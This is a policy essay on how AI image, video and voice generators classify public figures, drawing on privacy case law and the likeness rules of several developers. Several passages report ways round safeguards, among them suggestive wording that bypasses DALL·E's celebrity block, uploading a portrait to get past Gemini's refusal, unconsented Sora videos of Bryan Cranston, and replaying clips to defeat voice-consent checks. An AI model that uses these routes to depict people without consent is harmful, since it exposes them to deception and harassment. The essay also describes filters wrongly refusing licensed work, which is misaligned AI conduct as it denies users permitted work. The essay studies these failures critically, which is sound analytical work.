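An account's privacy setting shows who may look at its photos, but not how many people do or whether the owner has any public role. Adults' Instagram accounts are public unless their owners change the setting, so many public accounts belong to people with a few dozen followers who have never thought about it. Meta's own harassment policy requires more than a million followers for a person to count as a public figure based on follower count, while Muse Image set no minimum.

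Letting anyone see your photos is also different from agreeing to appear in new scenes. If the woman in the clip had a public account with her holiday photos, anyone who discovered her username could have used the feature to put her back in the car park, or anywhere else, without having to find and upload a picture. The mayor might have a public account too, but a cartoon of the mayor is acceptable because the mayor holds public office, and it would be just as acceptable if the account were private.

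Most of the prominent objectors were famous or represented famous people. They had agents, a union and journalists willing to print their complaints, so they could object within hours. A private person would have had to hear about the feature first.

### The four people tested

We can test each stand-in by adding a few facts about the four invented people. The prime minister has two million followers and Wikipedia articles in dozens of languages. The mayor has 900 followers, no Wikipedia article, and regular headlines in the town's newspaper. The film star has 700,000 followers and a popular Wikipedia article in the regional language, but none in English. The woman in the clip has 150 followers, and half a dozen news sites have named her in headlines. All four have public Instagram accounts.

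Under the legal tests described earlier, the prime minister and the mayor are public figures in matters relating to their offices, the star is a public figure at home, and the woman is a private person. The table shows how each stand-in would classify them.

| Stand-in | Prime minister | Mayor | Film star | Woman in the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State or national office | public | private (wrong) | private (wrong) | private |
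| Any elected office | public | public | private (wrong) | private |
| Over a million followers | public | private (wrong) | private (wrong) | private |
| Five headlines in two years, by local search | public | public | public | public (wrong) |
| Article in English Wikipedia | public | private (wrong) | private (wrong) | private |
| Popular article in the person's own language | public | private (wrong) | public | private |
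| Public Instagram account | public | public | public | public (wrong) |

Every stand-in correctly classifies the prime minister as public, so a developer that tested only national leaders would see no reason to prefer one stand-in to another. Stand-ins that miss local fame wrongly classify the mayor or the star as private, while those that respond to exposure alone wrongly classify the woman as public.

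The effect of these errors depends on the policy. If it permits cartoons of public figures only, a system that classifies the mayor as private will refuse a likeness that the policy permits (a wrongful refusal), and a system that classifies the woman as public will produce a likeness that the policy forbids (a wrongful allowance). Under a policy that is stricter about public figures, as OpenAI's was for DALL·E, the errors have the opposite effects. A system with no information about the film star could then produce the realistic jet scene, which would look like news to eight million people.

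No single row in the table classifies all four people correctly, but combining two of them does. A system would get everyone right if it counted as a public figure anyone who held elected office or had a popular Wikipedia article in their own language. It would still miss an appointed police chief, or a campaigner known across a city who has no Wikipedia article. Using local headlines as well could catch some of these people, if the system ignored anyone whose coverage all came from one minor event, as Wikipedia's editors try to do.

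The hardest case would be a star whose fans speak a language with a tiny Wikipedia and few news sites. Millions of people could know the star's face even though the system found nothing in any source it could search. The developer would have to ask people who live where the language is spoken whether the star is famous.

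## Fame that begins, fades or outlasts the person

A person's fame varies over time as well as between audiences. Mayors lose elections and actors stop working, so a lookup that classified all four test people correctly last year may misclassify some of them now.

One event can make a stranger famous overnight, usually before anyone can tell whether the event matters. Fame fades slowly, so nobody can name the day a retired minister became a private person again. Death has an exact date, but the person can no longer object to a likeness, and relatives may want to object for them.

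Former child stars became famous before they were old enough to choose it, and they no longer look the way people remember. Most captioned photographs of them probably date from their years of fame, so a model may draw the child when a user names the adult. This mistake would be minor in a cartoon about tax returns but serious in a romantic scene. A system therefore needs to check how old the person in the picture looks as well as who it is.

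### Why models are out of date

A model learns about people from text and pictures collected up to a certain date. If someone becomes prime minister after that date, the training data describe them as an opposition politician or don't mention them at all. Events shortly before the date are also thinly covered, because people go on writing about an event for years. A prime minister elected a month before the data end has only a month's worth of articles about their time in the job, while their predecessor may have ten years' worth.

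A model may classify a former public figure as a current one because old articles stay in its training data, and many of them use the present tense. An actor who retired in 2005 to run a garden centre may still appear to be a working film star.

Local officials are especially easy to miss because they get so little coverage. Suppose mayors serve four-year terms, a quarter of the posts come up for election each year, and a third of elections bring in somebody new. Two years after the training data end, about one mayor in six is someone the data do not identify as mayor. That person's name appears in the data with no office attached, just as a private citizen's would. Looking up current officeholders would correct most of these errors, at least for offices whose holders are listed somewhere.

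### How quickly people leave the news

In *Only 15 Minutes?* (2013), van de Rijt, Shor and colleagues measured how long fame lasts, using software that had scanned about 2,200 English-language news sources, most of them American, since November 2004. They took a random sample of about 100,000 names and counted the articles that mentioned each name in each year until 2008.

Minor fame disappeared quickly. For names with little coverage, the researchers give the example of one that appeared in 7 articles in the first year, 5 in the second and none in the next two. A typical name near the top appeared in 1,050, 1,250, 500 and 1,200 articles over four years. Among names with at least 100 mentions in 2008, 96 per cent of coverage went to names that had already been in the news three years earlier. Entertainers followed the same pattern, although scholars had thought their fame especially short-lived.

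Fame from a single event may be an exception. Live Science's *Lindsay Lohan Is Here to Stay* reports that van de Rijt contrasted the singer Leonard Cohen, still well known after more than 40 years, with Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009. Sullenberger proved an imperfect example, because Clint Eastwood made a film about him in 2016.

These results suggest that time matters most for people with a little fame. A model trained two years ago will seldom be wrong about whether an established film star is famous, but someone who made a few headlines can be obscure again within a year or two. The study measured news coverage, though, not how many people would recognise a face, and Van de Rijt and colleagues expect recognition to be steadier than coverage. Their data also predate TikTok, so the study can't show whether a face in a popular meme stays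 famous longer than a name in a headline.

### Courts that let public status persist

Newspapers followed the progress of William James Sidis, who lectured to mathematicians at eleven and graduated from Harvard at sixteen. He came to hate the attention and took work as a clerk that didn't require his mathematics. In 1937 The New Yorker found him in a rented room in Boston and profiled him in a series called "Where Are They Now?", describing his untidiness, his curious laugh and his collection of streetcar transfers. He sued for invasion of privacy.

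William James Sidis, a former child prodigy, lost his privacy suit over a *New Yorker* article in *Sidis v. F-R Publishing Corporation* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 1940). The judges called the article "merciless", but held that the public still had a legitimate interest in whether he had fulfilled his promise, even though he had spent years hiding. They left open whether some revelations about a former celebrity might be too intimate to publish.

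The case supports only limited conclusions because nobody disputed that the profile was true. Sidis had also sued under New York's statute on advertising and trade, and the judges rejected that claim because the magazine had kept to the facts. They noted that publishers and film producers had sometimes lost under the same statute after adding fiction. A generated scene of the adult Sidis sorting his transfers would be fiction, even if he did sort them.

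*Street v. National Broadcasting Co.*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in 1981, is a closer precedent for generated likenesses because it concerned a television drama with some invented scenes. In 1931 Victoria Price accused nine black youths of raping her and another woman on a freight train in Alabama. The trials, which began in Scottsboro, became a national controversy about race and justice. One judge, James Horton, threw out a conviction because he did not believe her. She later dropped out of public view. In the 1970s NBC broadcast a film about Horton that portrayed her as a perjurer and stated that she was dead. She was alive, by then named Victoria Price Street, and she sued.

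The trial judge thought Street was no longer a public figure after 40 years. Two of the three appeal judges disagreed. They held that someone who becomes a public figure in a controversy remains one for later discussion of it, reasoning that historians need as much room for error as the reporters who first covered the events. Street therefore had to prove actual malice. She lost because NBC had relied on Horton's written findings and a historian's book.

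Judge John Peck dissented, pointing out that an obscure woman could not answer a drama broadcast nationally, and that errors are harder to excuse when nobody is working to a deadline. "Events may be symbolic," he wrote, "but individuals are not mere symbols." Most American courts have sided with the majority, though the US Supreme Court has never settled the question.

Peck had the better argument about Street's ability to reply, but the majority's rule covers only discussion of the Scottsboro trials, so a false story about Street's later marriage would have fallen outside it. The rule also protected a broadcaster that had sources. If a user asks a model for a realistic scene of Victoria Price laughing in the witness box, that scene may have no source.

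### Courts that let people become private again

In 1915, Gabrielle Darley killed a man who had tricked her into prostitution, as The Conversation's *How a silent movie informs the current debate* recounts. A court acquitted her of murder. She married, became Gabrielle Melvin, and made friends who knew nothing about her past. In 1925, the film *The Red Kimono* told her story using her maiden name and was advertised as a true story. According to her complaint, her friends abandoned her.

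In *Melvin v. Reid* (1931), the California Court of Appeal let a woman sue over a film about her past. The judges accepted that anyone could make a film about the events, since these were in the public record of her trial, but they objected to using her real name for profit after she had built a new life. A model could apply the same compromise by depicting the old event with an invented face.

In *Briscoe v. Reader's Digest* (1971), California's Supreme Court let a man sue over an article that named him as a truck hijacker 11 years after the crime. But in *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004), it held that a man could not sue over a documentary that took its facts from public court records, even though he had served his prison sentence for helping to conceal a murder and had lived quietly since.

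A German in a similar position won his case. In January 1969 two men killed four soldiers at an army depot near Lebach and stole weapons. A friend who had helped plan the raid but did not take part was sentenced to six years in prison. As his release approached, the broadcaster ZDF prepared a docudrama that used his name, showed his photograph and had an actor play him. According to an annotated translation of the Federal Constitutional Court's decision, *BVerfGE 35, 202* (1973), the first court to hear his case thought he could not object because he was a "relative" person of contemporary history.

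The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 5 June 1973* (1973) barred ZDF from broadcasting a film about a serious crime if it named or portrayed one of the offenders. The judges agreed that current reporting on a serious crime normally outweighs the offender's privacy, but held that his "right to be left alone" grows stronger once the public knows what happened. They declined to set a period in months or years and asked whether a new broadcast would do significant new harm. They found that this one could turn people against him just as he was trying to rejoin society.

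The judges applied German portrait law to the actor's performance as well as the photographs, so ZDF could not have avoided the ruling by using a different face. They also thought that a realistic re-enactment gives viewers an "illusion of authenticity" and harms its subject more than a written report. Both points apply at least as strongly to generated video.

Offenders in Germany cannot block every film about their crimes. The two killers later tried to stop another broadcaster's film about Lebach, but the Constitutional Court allowed it in 1999, according to Schnur's *Constitutional Court Overturns Court Bans on Film Broadcast* (2000). Only people who already knew the men could have identified them from the film. Thirty years had also passed since the murders, which counted in the broadcaster's favour because the film was less likely to disrupt anyone's return to society.

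Online archives make it harder for people to leave their past behind, because old articles can appear when someone searches for their names. The Federal Constitutional Court (2019) considered the case of a man sentenced to life in prison for murder in 1982, whose name remained in a magazine's online archive. It overturned a ruling against him and sent the case back. Publishers need not rewrite their archives, but they may have to make an old article harder to find through a search for the person's name.

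EU delisting works similarly. Mario Costeja González, who won the 2014 case against Google, had objected to newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay debts. The EU's Court of Justice held that information that was lawful to process at first can become irrelevant or excessive over time. Google had to delist the notices, but the newspaper could keep them online.

American and German judges would all let people keep discussing the Scottsboro trials or the Lebach murders, but they disagree about whether the discussion may identify someone who has returned to private life. Text can often describe an event without identifying everyone involved, while a likeness by definition identifies the person. Developers have less reason than historians to follow *Street*, because their models can usually illustrate the event without reproducing the person's face.

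### The dead in Sora 2

In autumn 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, a video app built on its Sora 2 model. It blocked videos of living public figures who had not given permission, but allowed "historical figures". Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., the actor Robin Williams, the rapper Tupac Shakur and the physicist Stephen Hawking, among others. Williams's daughter Zelda wrote that the videos were not what her father would have wanted, and King's daughter Bernice asked people to stop.

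OpenAI responded that there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likenesses. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* (2025) reports that the company let representatives of the "recently deceased" ask it to block those people's likenesses. OpenAI did not define "recently"; Williams had died in 2014 and King in 1968.

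A term this vague doesn't give a model a clear rule. It might reasonably cover Williams, but few people would say that King died recently. OpenAI still restricted depictions of King. Its joint statement with his estate, which Rosenberg quotes in *Forgiveness Before Permission*, offered estates the same choice but didn't specify how recent the death had to be. Rosenberg objects that this left families to search for abuse and request its removal. That work is hardest for families without a lawyer or an organised estate.

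According to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), OpenAI acted only after estates and an actors' union protested, and it announced in March 2026 that it was closing the app. Its original distinction between living and dead people had some logic, since a dead person cannot suffer embarrassment or lose a job over a fake, and teachers have good reasons to recreate historical figures. But a realistic video can still mislead viewers about what Martin Luther King Jr. said, and seeing him mocked can still hurt his children.

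Any rule that is looser for the dead also depends on knowing who is dead. NBC's mistake about Victoria Price Street probably came from the historian whose book it used, who had failed to trace her and wrote that she died in 1961. A model trained on his book could have treated a living, obscure woman as a historical figure.

### Seventy years or forty

Likeness laws that continue after death last for a set number of years, such as 70 in California and 40 in New York. Both states limit this protection to people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death. New York's law applies to people who were legally resident there and died after it took effect in May 2021.

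If OpenAI had adopted New York's limit of 40 years after death, King's family would have lost control of his likeness in 2008, and Williams's family would keep control of his until 2054. Under California's 70-year limit, the dates would be 2038 and 2084. The longer limit better reflects how long close relatives may survive. Bernice King was five when her father died, and she was objecting to fakes of him 57 years later.

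Whether these laws apply can depend on where a person legally lived as well as when they died. Marilyn Monroe died at her Los Angeles home in 1962, but her executors told the tax authorities that her legal residence was New York. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that the company claiming her publicity rights was bound by that position and could not rely on California's law.

Fixed periods make sense for a commercial right, because buyers need to know when it ends, but they are less helpful for deciding what a model should draw. Since 2025 California has also required consent for some digital replicas of dead celebrities in films and recordings, with exceptions for satire, criticism and documentaries, among other uses. Applying these exceptions requires judging the picture as well as checking the date. The commercial-value test also excludes nearly everyone who dies. Germany's portrait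 law covers more people for less time, requiring relatives' consent for ten years after anyone's death, subject to its usual exceptions.

A developer could allow obvious cartoons of dead public figures from the start and block only realistic scenes that their families have not approved, for a fixed period of perhaps 70 years. It should keep treating people who were private when they died as private, since death gives them no public role.

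### Should public status expire?

An expiry date for the living would be easy to apply and give people some certainty. It would also spare them from proving that the public has forgotten them, which is hard to do without attracting attention. Sidis is now known mostly for his lawsuit about being left alone, and Costeja González is famous for the debts he wanted people to forget. The newspaper data suggest that a short period would do little harm in the case of minor figures, because most coverage of them has stopped by then.

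No single expiry period for public-figure status can suit both a prime minister and a person from a viral clip. If a dam fails 30 years after a prime minister approved it, a cartoonist should be able to draw the former leader beside the cracks. Expiry would protect powerful people just when the consequences of their decisions became clear. It is also unclear what should restart the period. If any new article did, a magazine could keep someone a public figure forever by publishing a "where are they now?" article every few years.

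How long someone remains a public figure should depend on why they became one, which avoids most of these problems. What an official did in office should remain open to comment for life, though unrelated parts of their life can become private after they leave. A retired film star can remain a fair subject for jokes about the films, but not about their life since retiring. Someone known for one event should become private again after perhaps two years, if they ever counted as public. New articles about the same event should not extend that period, but a new public role should start a new one.

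Adulthood is the natural point to reassess whether a child star is a public figure. Natalie Portman, one of the most-mentioned entertainers in van de Rijt and colleagues' sample, began acting as a child and continued, so her adult career makes her a public figure. A system should treat someone like Sidis, who gave up public life, as private unless the request concerns what he did as a prodigy. Even then, it should avoid generating realistic new scenes of him as a child.

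The two-year period is a policy choice, not a scientific finding. A developer that chose five years would protect fewer people from unwanted revivals of old stories, but would refuse fewer harmless jokes about last year's news. The Lebach judges' objection to fixed periods has some force, because an old story can do new harm on any date. But a model that answers millions of requests can't examine each life as closely as those judges did, so a default period with exceptions seems a reasonable compromise.

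### The woman in the clip over ten years

A week after the parking clip appears, the woman is at the height of her fame, but the model's training data contain nothing about her. A web lookup finds only headlines about the clip, which don't give her a public role. The fake apology is especially dangerous now because viewers half expect an apology and she may be about to make a real one. The system should refuse to make the fake apology or the realistic jet scene, and offer to draw the cartoon with an invented driver.

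After a year the reporters have probably moved on, but newer models may have learned her face from the clip and the memes that followed. They could then draw her from her name or a description just when people no longer have any reason to discuss her. By then, more of the requests may come from people who know her personally, such as a colleague or a former partner. A system should still refuse all three requests, and if it wrongly counted her as public in the first week, it should be close to reversing that decision.

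Ten years after the clip spread, the woman in it may have a new job and colleagues who have never seen it. A realistic picture of the quarrel would draw attention to an embarrassing moment again, much as the film *The Red Kimono* revived Gabrielle Darley's trial. A documentary about online shaming could re-enact the quarrel with an invented face and lose very little. If the clip had led to a national argument about parking enforcement and she had campaigned in it, *Street* would support later commentary on her part in that argument, but not on her life since. If she were now standing for the town council, voters could fairly joke about her temper, and the system should draw a cartoon about it when asked.

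## Developers' rules: block, allow with opt-out, or require consent

Developers have tried three kinds of rules for depicting living people. A blocking rule forbids depictions of public figures, an opt-out rule allows them until the person objects, and a consent rule forbids them until the person agrees. OpenAI has used all three since 2023, sometimes two in the same product at once.

### Blocking without a definition

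OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a thorough attempt at blocking. ChatGPT wrote the prompts for the image model, and OpenAI used this step to remove names. "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" became a political leader on a beach in Hawaii, and LeBron James became a professional basketball player. ChatGPT could also refuse a request, a blocklist caught particular names, and a classifier checked finished pictures for famous faces.

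The company added the check on finished pictures because an early version sometimes drew real celebrities in response to prompts that named no one, such as "a famous pop-star". Testers also got recognisable public figures by typing words that suggested them.

Removing a name from a prompt was a way of refusing the request without telling the user. A satirist who asked for Kim got a generic politician, so the picture no longer mocked a specific person.

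OpenAI didn't define "public figure" in the document. In practice the term covered anyone who was on the blocklist or whom the classifier recognised. The company's test of the block had the same limitation. GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts asking for public figures, then helped to identify the faces in the resulting pictures, and people reviewed its labels. OpenAI found no public figures in the pictures once all the safeguards were in place. But GPT-4 had chosen whom to request, and it was unlikely to pick the mayor of a small town. The reviewers also might not have recognised a film star known in only one region.

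Google's documents have a similar gap. On Vertex AI, Google's service for selling its models to businesses, one image filter is labeled "Celebrity". Google Cloud says it detects photorealistic depictions of celebrities in the request or the finished image. The matching filter for Veo, Google's video model, rejects photorealistic depictions of a "prominent person", although Google Cloud mentions an allowlist for approved projects. Neither page defines its term. Both terms suggest fame rather than office, so the mayor probably falls outside them, and whether the film star counts depends on whose idea of a celebrity Google used. The filters cover only photorealistic pictures, so they should let through a cartoon of either person.

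A filter that blocks famous faces also blocks uses the person has licensed, unless developers have a working way to prove consent. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, the developer Xerost described building a service that makes short videos of a celebrity artist. Xerost reported having a signed licence from the artist and the artist's agency, but Google's system rejected the artist's photo before generation began. Xerost asked on Google's forum how to prove the licence and was told to contact a sales representative or try another forum.

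A chatbot can also refuse a request that only names a person but accept one that includes their photo. *Google's AI refuses to generate deepfakes unless you give it a photo*, in Digital Camera World, describes a 2025 test in which Google's Gemini refused to make a picture of Donald Trump but produced a recognisable one after the reviewer uploaded Trump's official portrait.

Google has since loosened parts of its rule. In a September 2025 copy of Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, the setting that allowed pictures of adults excluded celebrities. By February 2026, the same setting allowed adults "including celebrities". Google's *Enum ProminentPeople.Known* documents a newer setting that lets each business customer allow or block "prominent people" and allows them by default. Customers can therefore decide whether to block famous people, but Google still decides who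 is famous, because customers can only turn the category on or off.

### Allowing with an opt-out

When OpenAI dropped its general block on images of public figures in March 2025, it still sought to block photorealistic images, though not cartoons, of public figures who were minors. Users could generate a photorealistic picture of an invented child but could not edit a photo of a real one, and OpenAI treated famous children like the children in uploaded photos. This seems right, since the argument that public figures chose exposure is weakest for children.

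The rule requires a system to determine a person's age. For uploads, OpenAI used a classifier that sorted pictures by whether they showed a realistic child, a realistic adult or neither. The company set it to treat borderline faces as children, so the system would have refused some young-looking adults' photos of themselves. When a user types a name instead, there is no face to classify, so the system needs either the person's age or an estimate of it from the finished picture.

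OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) linked to a form that adult public figures could use to opt out of being depicted by the model. The same page forbade users to edit a picture of any real person without their explicit consent. OpenAI thus had an opt-out rule for typed names and a consent rule for uploads. For example, a user could type the prime minister's name and get a cartoon without permission, but needed the prime minister's consent to make the same cartoon from an official portrait.

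This combination gave the woman in the viral clip more protection than it appears to, because the model was unlikely to know her name and uploading her image required her consent. But the system could not check whether she had consented, so her protection depended on the user obeying the rule.

On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison wondered in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* whether there would be a "stampede" of public figures opting out. About two weeks later, a commentary from the Australian university UTS (2025) observed that the country's politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know they could.

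### Sora's cameos

OpenAI chose the consent rule for Sora 2, its video model. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company didn't support making videos of public figures from text at launch in September 2025, and it blocked videos of real people unless they had agreed through a feature called cameo. New users recorded themselves from several angles and while speaking, then chose whether other people could put them in videos (WYSU, 2025).

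Recording a cameo was a much stronger form of consent than ticking a box, because the person depicted had to take part and could change their mind later. Fame also seemed irrelevant, since the model wouldn't depict either a prime minister or a private citizen until they had recorded a cameo.

Users made videos with the face and voice of the actor Bryan Cranston, who hadn't agreed to appear. He took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. On 20 October 2025 OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston, the union and several talent agencies. Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* quotes OpenAI's promise of "strengthened guardrails" for the voices and likenesses of people who do not opt in.

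OpenAI's policy had forbidden the Cranston videos from the first day, so the failure was in enforcement. To refuse a video of someone who hasn't consented, a system must first detect that the person in it is real. A text prompt comes with no photo to match against a register of cameos, so the system has to recognise Cranston from the words of the prompt or from the finished video. A consent rule removes the need to decide whether Cranston is important, but it relies on much the same recognition as a block on celebrities.

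TheWrap's *Protecting Your Likeness From AI* reports that some talent agencies responded by sending OpenAI opt-out notices for their clients. They shouldn't have needed to, because a consent rule blocks the use of a person's likeness unless that person agrees. Once enforcement failed, famous people had to object to get the protection the rule already gave them, and those without an agency had to do it themselves. The exception for the dead caused further confusion, and Fortune (2025) found it unclear how OpenAI would decide who counted as a public figure or a historical one.

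By March 2026 OpenAI had renamed cameos "characters". According to its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), people could see and delete any video that used their character, including other users' drafts. They could also withdraw permission or turn on stricter limits against embarrassing scenes.

The same document announced a much weaker form of consent for everyone else. Users could now turn photos of family and friends into videos after attesting that the people in them had agreed. OpenAI applied stricter safety limits to these videos than to characters, but the people in the photos didn't have to do anything, or even know about the videos. The company continued to block public figures unless they had made a character. Being a public figure therefore began to matter again, because it brought a stricter consent rule. A film star whom the system recognised had to consent personally, but a user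 could make a video of a private person by falsely attesting that the person had agreed.

This arrangement had little time to work, because OpenAI announced on 24 March, the day after the document was dated, that it was closing Sora. The company wanted to concentrate its staff and scarce computing power on other products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* puts Sora's losses at roughly a million dollars a day and its daily users at less than half their peak of about a million. The app and website closed on 26 April, and access for outside programmers was due to end on 24 September.

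Sora's closure is weak evidence about whether consent rules work. Its costs would have been a problem under any likeness policy. Some users may have left because they couldn't make videos of celebrities, but the usage figures don't separate them from users who got bored or left because of the limit on free videos.

### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, forbid using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This clause covers voices as well as realistic pictures, and it doesn't mention public figures, so it applies to everyone equally. It would allow an obvious cartoon of any of the four test people but forbid a fake apology from any of them that was meant to pass as real. The realistic jet scene would also need consent, unless something in the picture made clear that it was invented.

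The rule works well for the prime minister but less well for the woman in the clip, because it doesn't protect her from cartoons. She would have to rely on the separate ban on harassment, which might cover a hundred mocking cartoons but probably wouldn't cover just one.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are stricter for uploads. Users may not use the features that accept pictures and videos to reproduce anyone's likeness without express consent and all necessary rights, with no exception for cartoons or public figures. Read literally, the terms preserve an inconsistency from 2025, when a cartoonist could type a politician's name but needed permission to upload the politician's portrait. OpenAI also advises users who depict real people to upload a reference photo for accuracy and to make sure they have permission, so a cartoonist who followed this advice would have to ask the politician.

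Neither document mentions the opt-out form. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 also doesn't mention an opt-out or a special rule for public figures. It puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a miscellaneous category alongside religious satire. A model trained on these texts would have to judge whether a picture could deceive or compromise someone, with very little guidance on whether the person's office matters.

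xAI's clearest rule on likenesses, introduced after the Grok scandal, blocks revealing edits of real people, whether or not they are famous. Meta uses its definition of public figures only in its rules on what people may post, and it has withdrawn Muse Image's feature for depicting Instagram users.

Midjourney, an image-generation company, has long told users in its community guidelines to avoid offensive or inflammatory pictures of celebrities and public figures. In 2024 it also blocked pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the US presidential election. Its guidelines are stricter about mocking famous people than about mocking others, although courts in the US and Europe protect public figures least against mockery.

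In February 2026, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, suspended a feature of its Seedance 2.0 video model after users found that it could produce a person's voice from a photo of their face. The company also stopped accepting photos and videos of real people as references, and it required users who wanted a digital double of themselves to record a live check first. Chinese regulations in force since 2023 similarly require services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to get the separate consent of the person concerned.

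The table sets these rules side by side, with the date of each where the rule has changed recently.

| Developer | Who counts as public | Effect of status | How a person can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | No category in the likeness rule | None | Report misuse; in 2025, public figures could also use an opt-out form |
| Google Cloud, 2026 | "Celebrity" or "prominent person", undefined | Tightens the rule where the filter is on | No opt-out list in the filter documents |
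| xAI, January 2026 | No category in the rule on revealing edits | None | Report the image, or request its removal under US law |
| Meta, for posts | State or national office, over a million followers, or substantial news coverage | Loosens the rule | Report the post; private adults can have unwanted manipulated images removed |
| Midjourney | "Celebrities" and "public figures", undefined | Tightens the rule | Report the image to moderators |
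| ByteDance, February 2026 | No category in the rule on reference photos | None | Complain to the platform |

Of the developers in the table, only Meta gives a test that an outsider could apply, and Meta wrote it for moderators who review finished posts. The developers that use fame to restrict what their models generate don't define who counts as famous. As a result, users whose requests are blocked can't tell whether the system classified the person they asked for correctly, and people who want protection can't tell whether they qualify.

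### Consent checks for voices

Voice tools can check consent in a way that image tools mostly can't, because they can require the speaker to say something new. ElevenLabs, one of the largest voice-generation companies, uses such a check for its more accurate type of clone. The user must read a displayed text aloud within a short time, and software compares the reading with the recordings they uploaded. If the voices don't match, the system blocks the clone. The check doesn't require identifying the speaker, so it can protect the mayor of a small town as well as a film star.

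But ElevenLabs has also offered instant cloning from a short sample, and users only had to confirm that they had the right to use the voice. In early 2024 it began a blocklist of the best-known voices, which it called "no-go voices", starting with candidates for US president and UK prime minister. Candidacy is a sensible basis for such a list because the company can look up who is running, but the list did not protect the mayor, whose recorded council meetings anyone can download.

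In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published a comparison of six voice-cloning services. It tried to clone voices from publicly available recordings. Four services, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, had no technical means of ensuring that the speaker had agreed, and relied on users to tick a box or make a similar declaration. Descript made cloning without consent harder by asking for a recorded statement of consent, and Resemble AI did so by asking for audio recorded on the spot.

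Someone can get around a requirement to record live by playing an old clip into the microphone. A statement with new wording is harder to fake, though a user could generate it with a voice clone from another company's product. All six companies told users to get permission, but most accepted the user's word that they had it. A consent rule in a company's terms therefore doesn't show what its software enforces. The comparison covered products as they were in early 2025, and companies may have changed their checks since.

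A reliable consent check would block the recorded apology whether the voice was the mayor's, the film star's or that of the woman in the clip, because none of them would read out the consent text. It would also block an obvious parody in the prime minister's voice. To allow the parody, the company would have to exempt holders of public office, and it would then need to know who they are.

When a user describes a voice in words, the developer has no sample to check. OpenAI offers business customers a tool called Prompt-to-Voice, which generates voices from such descriptions. The company's service terms forbid using the tool to reproduce a real person's voice without express consent, but a user could describe an actor's accent, age and way of pausing without giving a name. To catch this, the system would have to detect that the result sounded like the actor.

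### Who is "important enough"?

The best argument against asking developers to decide who is a public figure comes from OpenAI itself. Jang (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, explained why the company had replaced its block with an opt-out list. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have good uses for pictures of public figures, and a developer can't foresee most of them. The cost of refusing is easy to overlook, because nobody sees the pictures that people never made.
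2. Rules should apply equally to everyone, whatever their status.
3. A rule that singles out public figures forces the developer to decide who is "important enough" to be covered, and employees of an AI company have no special authority to decide that.
4. The people depicted know better than the company whether they object.
5. The company should therefore allow depictions by default, and let anyone its models can depict join an opt-out list.

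The first step is sound. Under the old rule, DALL·E 3 produced a generic politician on a beach instead of the person requested, which failed the user but would have passed OpenAI's safety tests.

An opt-out lets people decide for themselves only if they know that the model can draw them, learn that there is a list, find the form, and repeat the process for each company. If national politicians with press offices didn't know about OpenAI's form, the mayor of a small town is unlikely to. One reader commenting on Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" people, a fair question because OpenAI's documents offered the form to public figures. If an unknown person applied, OpenAI staff might have had to decide whether they were public enough to be removed.

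Jang's wording was broader and covered "anyone who can be depicted by our models". This avoids having to check whether people are public figures before they can opt out, but eligibility still depends partly on fame. *NAMESAKES* found that image models tend to draw people from their names more accurately the more famous they are. Who needs the opt-out list therefore depends on the captions in the training data. The film star becomes depictable when enough captioned photos from the region enter the data, perhaps between one version of the model and the next, without any employee judging that the star is important. Nobody would notify the star, who could find out only by trying their own name in every new model.

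Uploads make the public-figure test meaningless, because a model can depict anyone who has a photo online. An opt-out list would have to be open to everybody, and nearly everybody would be missing from it. OpenAI responded by requiring consent for uploads, which is a better rule for private people. Its opt-out list therefore only ever applied to people famous enough for the model to depict without an uploaded photo.

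The prime minister is the hardest case for Jang's argument. Nothing in OpenAI's published clause stopped a head of government from opting out, so a prime minister could have ended cartoons of themselves on a service with hundreds of millions of users. If OpenAI honoured the request, it would give the most powerful people a veto over satire. If it refused because prime ministers have to put up with cartoons, it would be deciding who is important after all, even though it calls the list voluntary.

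Defenders of the opt-out reply, with good reason, that any list of famous people would be worse. Company employees would write it, mostly from sources in English, and it would go out of date whenever, for example, a mayor lost an election. People on it wouldn't know they were there. The people affected by errors in an opt-out list can at least correct them, and everyone on the list has asked to be there. The DALL·E 3 blocklist supports this argument, since nobody outside OpenAI could inspect it or ask to be taken off it.

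This is a good reason not to keep a secret list of celebrities, but a much weaker objection to a published test based on something other than fame. For example, a developer could allow cartoons of anyone who holds elected office. That test doesn't require the developer to rank anyone's importance, and because officeholding is a matter of record, a mayor and the mayor's critics can both check whether it applies.

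OpenAI already makes this kind of judgement about text. People can ask it to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* lists the factors it weighs. These include the person's "role in public life" and whether the information relates to that role, how old the information is, and whether the person was a child at the time. They are close to the European tests for delisting. The comparison is imperfect because applicants send evidence and proof of identity, and reviewers have far longer to decide than an image model does. But a request to join an opt-out list also comes with a name and a reason, and reviewers have time to consider it. They could accept the prime minister's objection to realistic scenes and reject the objection to cartoons about the government.

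An opt-out list suits the film star best. The star holds no public office that citizens need to discuss, may have an agent to fill in forms, and might enjoy some fan pictures and hate others. The woman in the clip needs protection before she has heard of any list. A company can provide it by refusing to depict people with no public role unless they have agreed.

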